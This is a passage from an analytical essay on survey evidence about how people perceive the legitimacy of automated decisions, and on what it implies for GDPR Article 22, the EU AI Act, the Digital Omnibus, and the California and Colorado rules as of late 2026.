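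The average ratings were 8.94 with oversight, −3.86 with notice and −26.39 with neither. Decisions made by people without a program averaged −8.72, so respondents rated a supervised program higher than human officials who made errors at the same rates. The 23-point gap between notice and neither may overstate the benefit of notice, because respondents were told outright that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight" and may have marked it down for an admitted failure. Companies in Surveys 2, 3, 4 and 7 did not mention the subject, which differs from admitting that they provide neither.

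The benefit of oversight also depended on the decision:

| Government decision | Gain from oversight over notice |
|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | 2.34 |
| How to divide school funds | 8.68 |
| Which health services patients receive | 12.72 |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | 16.77 |
| Who gets parole | 18.98 |

When a human oversaw the program, the type of decision no longer had a statistically significant effect on the rating. This contradicted Waldman and Martin's prediction that oversight would help less as decisions became more important.

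The two studies used the same slider and recruited from the same website, yet their estimates for oversight differ by more than 17 points (11.08 for government, −6.49 for companies). People may simply expect more supervision from a government than from a company, and Waldman and Martin warn that the two have different sources of legitimacy. The decisions also differ. Potholes are the closest thing in the government study to a minor decision, and there the gain from oversight was not statistically significant. The company surveys included ads and music, where a supervisor might seem equally pointless. The published tables pool these with hiring and insurance, so they cannot show whether oversight helped in those more important cases. Even if pooling hides a gain there, it does not easily explain an overall loss of six points.

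The error rates are a better candidate. Every government vignette reported that a review had found between 10 and 50 per cent of the decisions to be wrong. A respondent who has just read that the wrong prisoner stays in prison 40 per cent of the time can see why human oversight would be useful. The company vignettes gave no error rates, and in Survey 5 they mentioned no problems. The penalty for oversight then shrank to −2.78 when respondents learned about the data and to around zero when they learned the outcome. This is the direction one would expect if people value oversight as a remedy for visible problems. Even so, oversight never scored clearly higher than notice in the company surveys, perhaps because a single bad outcome need not be a mistake. The government study cannot settle the question because all its vignettes included errors.

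The number of options probably explains less. Respondents in the company surveys rated many vignettes in a row, and a supervisor may look weak next to an appeal or an outside audit. But a notice should look weak next to them too, and oversight did worse than notice. Differences in wording do not explain much either. Companies hired a professional "to oversee the automated decision", and governments hired one "to oversee the decision". Some government vignettes specified a "privacy professional", who seems poorly suited to checking which potholes need repair. If anything, that should have reduced the benefit of oversight.

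The human's role may matter more. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, a bank employee stepped in only when the program had low confidence in its own decision. This had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did. In exploratory results, oversight slightly lowered ratings of the bank's consistency and freedom from bias. Yet 75 of the 267 participants, including some who had read about the employee, asked in their comments for more human involvement. They seem to have wanted something other than occasional quality control.

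Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a larger role for the human. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment with 223 participants about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided, and the owner received a warning letter based on its output. In the other, the AI only flagged the property, and a civil servant judged the case and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the arrangement with the civil servant as considerably more able and more benevolent, and about 1.25 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale. Average benevolence ratings were still below the midpoint in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to +3.

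Yurrita and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little because the humans in them monitored a program, while the civil servant in their own study made the decision. They also note that they used different measures, asking about the decision-maker before fairness, and they did not measure legitimacy. Their suggestion fits the company surveys well, since a professional who oversees an automated decision leaves the program in charge, but the professional in the government study had much the same role and still earned 11 points. Oversight helped in the two studies of public bodies and not in the two of companies. None of the four put the same overseer in both settings, so they cannot separate the effect of the institution from that of the human's role.

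## What the findings mean for law on automated decisions

Martin and Waldman end their paper with advice for lawmakers. Their main example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It covers decisions that a program makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Their argument has four steps:

1. The GDPR and most proposals for new laws rely on procedure to protect people from unfair automated decisions.
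2. Most procedures do not make people see these decisions as more legitimate. Only an appeal does, and outcomes matter far more.
3. When a program uses race or an arbitrary factor, people see almost any decision as illegitimate, whatever the procedure.
4. Lawmakers should therefore consider "more substantive limits on algorithmic inputs and uses" instead of procedural safeguards.

A limit on inputs might bar an insurer from using race, and a limit on uses might bar an employer from letting a program reject applicants. Martin and Waldman addressed their advice to policymakers in the United States, which had no federal law of this kind, and cautioned them about copying the GDPR. They also suggested that a company might gain legitimacy by giving up a discriminatory program, though they did not test this.

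The second step is weaker than they suggest, because ratings were mostly higher in the surveys with safeguards than in the matching surveys without them. The other steps also have problems.

### Article 22 already limits uses and inputs

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant automated decisions. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Martin and Waldman instead describe it as letting companies automate significant decisions if they adopt suitable safeguards. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls the article a "general ban" with listed exceptions, and the EU's Court of Justice took much the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, after the study came out. The article's fourth paragraph also forbids companies to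 base these decisions on sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Martin and Waldman's main example of procedural law therefore already limits both when companies may automate decisions and what data they may use, as the two recommend.

The surveys also seem to support its procedural part more than Martin and Waldman acknowledge. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This closely resembles an appeal, the one safeguard Martin and Waldman credit, and adds the chance to be heard that Tyler thought important.

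Article 22's weakness is that it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employer has a recruiter properly review the program's ranking, a rejected applicant has no right under the article to contest the result. The employer has then replaced the right to contest, which did best of the safeguards in the company surveys, with human oversight, which never clearly did better than a notice. The SCHUFA judgment makes this limit harder to exploit, because the court held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who really decides may also be worth having, since people in the holiday-rental experiment by Yurrita and colleagues found the process fairer when a civil servant made the final decision.

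### What audits do when nobody notices

The surveys measured how people react to hearing about an audit or an impact assessment, but could not measure what audits and assessments achieve. If an audit finds that a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and the employer fixes the program, more applicants get a fair decision even if they never hear about the audit.

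The design rules out any benefit of this kind, which is the main reason for having an audit. Because the details varied independently, an audited program was as likely to use race as one with only a notice. That is the right way to isolate people's reaction to the word "audit".

Martin and Waldman recommend testing for arbitrary or morally dubious factors, which they say matters more for perceived legitimacy than a better notice or impact statement. However, a test is also a procedure, and the audit in their vignettes did little to raise legitimacy ratings. Their data suggest that people would welcome removing such factors, but not that people reward a company for looking for them.

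### Proxies for race

Respondents read a plain statement that a decision was partly based on someone's race. Rejected applicants rarely learn anything so definite, and the company itself may not know that race played a part. A lender can delete race from its records and still use postcodes, which reveal much the same thing in a segregated city. The postcode is then a proxy for race, and a program can learn to rely on a proxy without anyone intending it.

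Martin and Waldman warn companies about "proxies for race" as well as race itself, but none of their surveys presented a factor as a proxy. The closest was their neutral comparison case, a person's online activity, searches and purchases. This data can reveal a good deal about ethnicity, yet it seems to have lowered ratings far less than naming race did. Respondents apparently objected to race when it was named but did not look for it in data that might stand in for it.

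A ban on race as an input might satisfy the public while still allowing discrimination by proxy. Market pressure won't prevent this, because a company doesn't risk its reputation by using a proxy its customers never find out about, so someone outside the market has to check for proxies.

Checking a program for bias usually requires the data that a ban would keep out. To find out whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs to know, or at least estimate, who belongs to which group. EU lawmakers accepted this in 2026, when they amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the amended act lets a wider range of companies process sensitive data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary. A sensible limit on inputs would have to distinguish between using race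 to make decisions and using it to check for bias. It is unclear whether customers would make the same distinction.

### Whether public belief should guide the law

The conclusion also assumes that the law should try to make decisions look legitimate, a premise Martin and Waldman do not defend. Stone and Mittelstadt, two philosophers of technology, object to relying on public belief in this way. Their paper *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats legitimacy as the question of when one party may hold power over another. Someone who says that the police use facial recognition illegitimately is making a claim about the practice, so a poll showing that most people approve of it would not refute them. People can also be badly wrong, as they were about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct became public.

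Stone and Mittelstadt expect more mistakes of this kind about automated decisions because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep their programs secret. Decision-makers can then have a "veneer of legitimacy" without meeting the conditions that would justify their power. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Waldman and Martin's companion study of government decisions as an example of research on what people believe. They complain that it is often unclear whether scholars who do such research are setting the moral question aside, confusing it with the factual one, or assuming that belief settles it.

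In the company study, Martin and Waldman explicitly set the moral question aside. Stone and Mittelstadt grant that perceptions have practical value, because public disapproval can force companies to change, as it did in the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. The surveys themselves leave little to argue about.

The objection is more serious for the policy argument. Failing to raise perceived legitimacy is hardly a reason to drop notices, since a notice may be how someone learns that they have a legal claim. And if appeals do raise perceived legitimacy, a company with a bad program and a courteous appeals board may win acceptance it does not deserve. From this point of view, it is almost good news that notices and impact assessments did little to raise perceived legitimacy, because safeguards that have no such effect cannot mislead people into accepting a bad program.

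Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that many ordinary business powers, such as screening applicants or pricing insurance, may already be legitimate because democratic governments made the laws that allow them. They are more concerned with new power, such as that of a firm whose hiring software may decide which qualities count in thousands of workplaces where it employs nobody. The vignettes left out who had built the program, so the findings don't show how people feel about a software seller having that power.

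Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms as the policies expect, so requiring oversight legitimises flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

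In the companion study, oversight made government programs seem more legitimate even though respondents knew how often the decisions were wrong. They may have assumed that the supervisor would catch the errors. If Green is right that supervisors often miss them, the extra legitimacy is unearned.

### What the laws require

The table compares the main requirements that European and American rules place on companies that use automated decision systems. The European rules are the GDPR, including duties outside Article 22, and the AI Act. The two American examples are California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, as approved in September 2025, and Colorado's AI law, as passed in May 2024.

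| | GDPR | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California (2025 text) | Colorado (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, before use | Yes, before the decision |
| Assessment | Impact assessment | Conformity assessment; some users also assess effects on rights | Risk assessment | Yearly impact assessment |
| Human oversight | Human intervention on request | Yes | Not required | Human review on appeal, where feasible |
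| Appeal | Right to contest | None, but a right to an explanation | Optional, as an alternative to an opt-out | Yes |
| Limits on inputs or uses | Ban with exceptions; restrictions on sensitive data | Separate bans, for instance on some social scoring | Right to opt out, with exceptions | Duty of care to prevent discrimination |

None of the four laws generally requires a yearly outside audit for bias like the one in the vignettes. The nine surveys also didn't mention any law, so everything the study implies about these laws is a prediction.

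### Europe in December 2026

Article 22 is in force and unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then more easily argue that it needs to automate its refusals.

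Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less enthusiastic. By May 2026 they had restored the wording "right not to be subject", according to Barczentewicz, who supports the reform and regrets the change. They had also moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, kept the point there and added that a company should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

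The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Other parts of the text had changed since the spring, so the June wording on Article 22 may not be final. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks can begin (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) cites a forecast that this will happen in February 2027. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

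Human and automated decisions received similar ratings in Surveys 1 and 7. This suggests that, if the Commission got its way, companies could move refusals from staff to programs with little loss of acceptance, provided that people could still contest them. In the RAND experiment, however, people judged algorithms more harshly than staff, which suggests a greater loss. The right to contest seems safer to defend, because the case for it does not depend on which result is right.

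The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. They also cover targeted job advertisements, which resemble one of the decisions that respondents rated as least critical. Barczentewicz notes that amendments to the Act postpone the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Council gave the amendments final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cornelißen reports that the new deadlines have been in force since July.

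Once the duties apply, people will mostly encounter them as notices, assessments and human oversight. The company surveys suggest that these would do little to increase acceptance, but the companion study suggests that oversight would clearly increase it when a public body makes the decision. Neither study tested an explanation of the individual decision, which is the most direct help the act gives someone who has been refused.

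The EU AI Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, come closer to what Martin and Waldman want. One forbids scoring people on their social behaviour if this leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Respondents rated decisions as less legitimate if the day of the week was a factor, which suggests that the public would support such a rule. But the surveys did not measure whether people wanted the law to forbid the decisions they disliked.

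### California and Colorado

California's regulations apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. As approved in 2025, they gave companies already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it worked in their case, and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

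The study's findings suggest that the appeal would do more for perceived legitimacy than the notice, at least among people who receive bad news. They don't show what effect opting out would have, since it lets people choose who or what decides before anything has gone wrong. The six-country survey by Kaiser and colleagues suggests that many people would opt out, but the American surveys that found people evenly split suggest that many would not. As with Article 22, a company can avoid these rules by giving a human a real part in the decision. California's test for this is fairly demanding. The person must know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

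Colorado's 2024 law covered both of the study's pivotal decisions, employment and insurance. It required notice, impact assessments, a statement of reasons after a refusal, and a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. It also required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in how a system affected protected groups. In August 2025 the legislature could not agree on changes, so it postponed the start to 30 June 2026 to allow time to try again. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do in December 2026.

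As a design, though, it addresses more of the study's findings than the other three. The appeal should soften reactions to refusals. The duty of care covers proxies as well as race itself, because it applies to a system's effects on different groups as well as to the data it uses. If the duty worked, fewer people would suffer discrimination, but the surveys give no reason to expect it to raise perceived legitimacy, since most of those people would never have known that race played a part.
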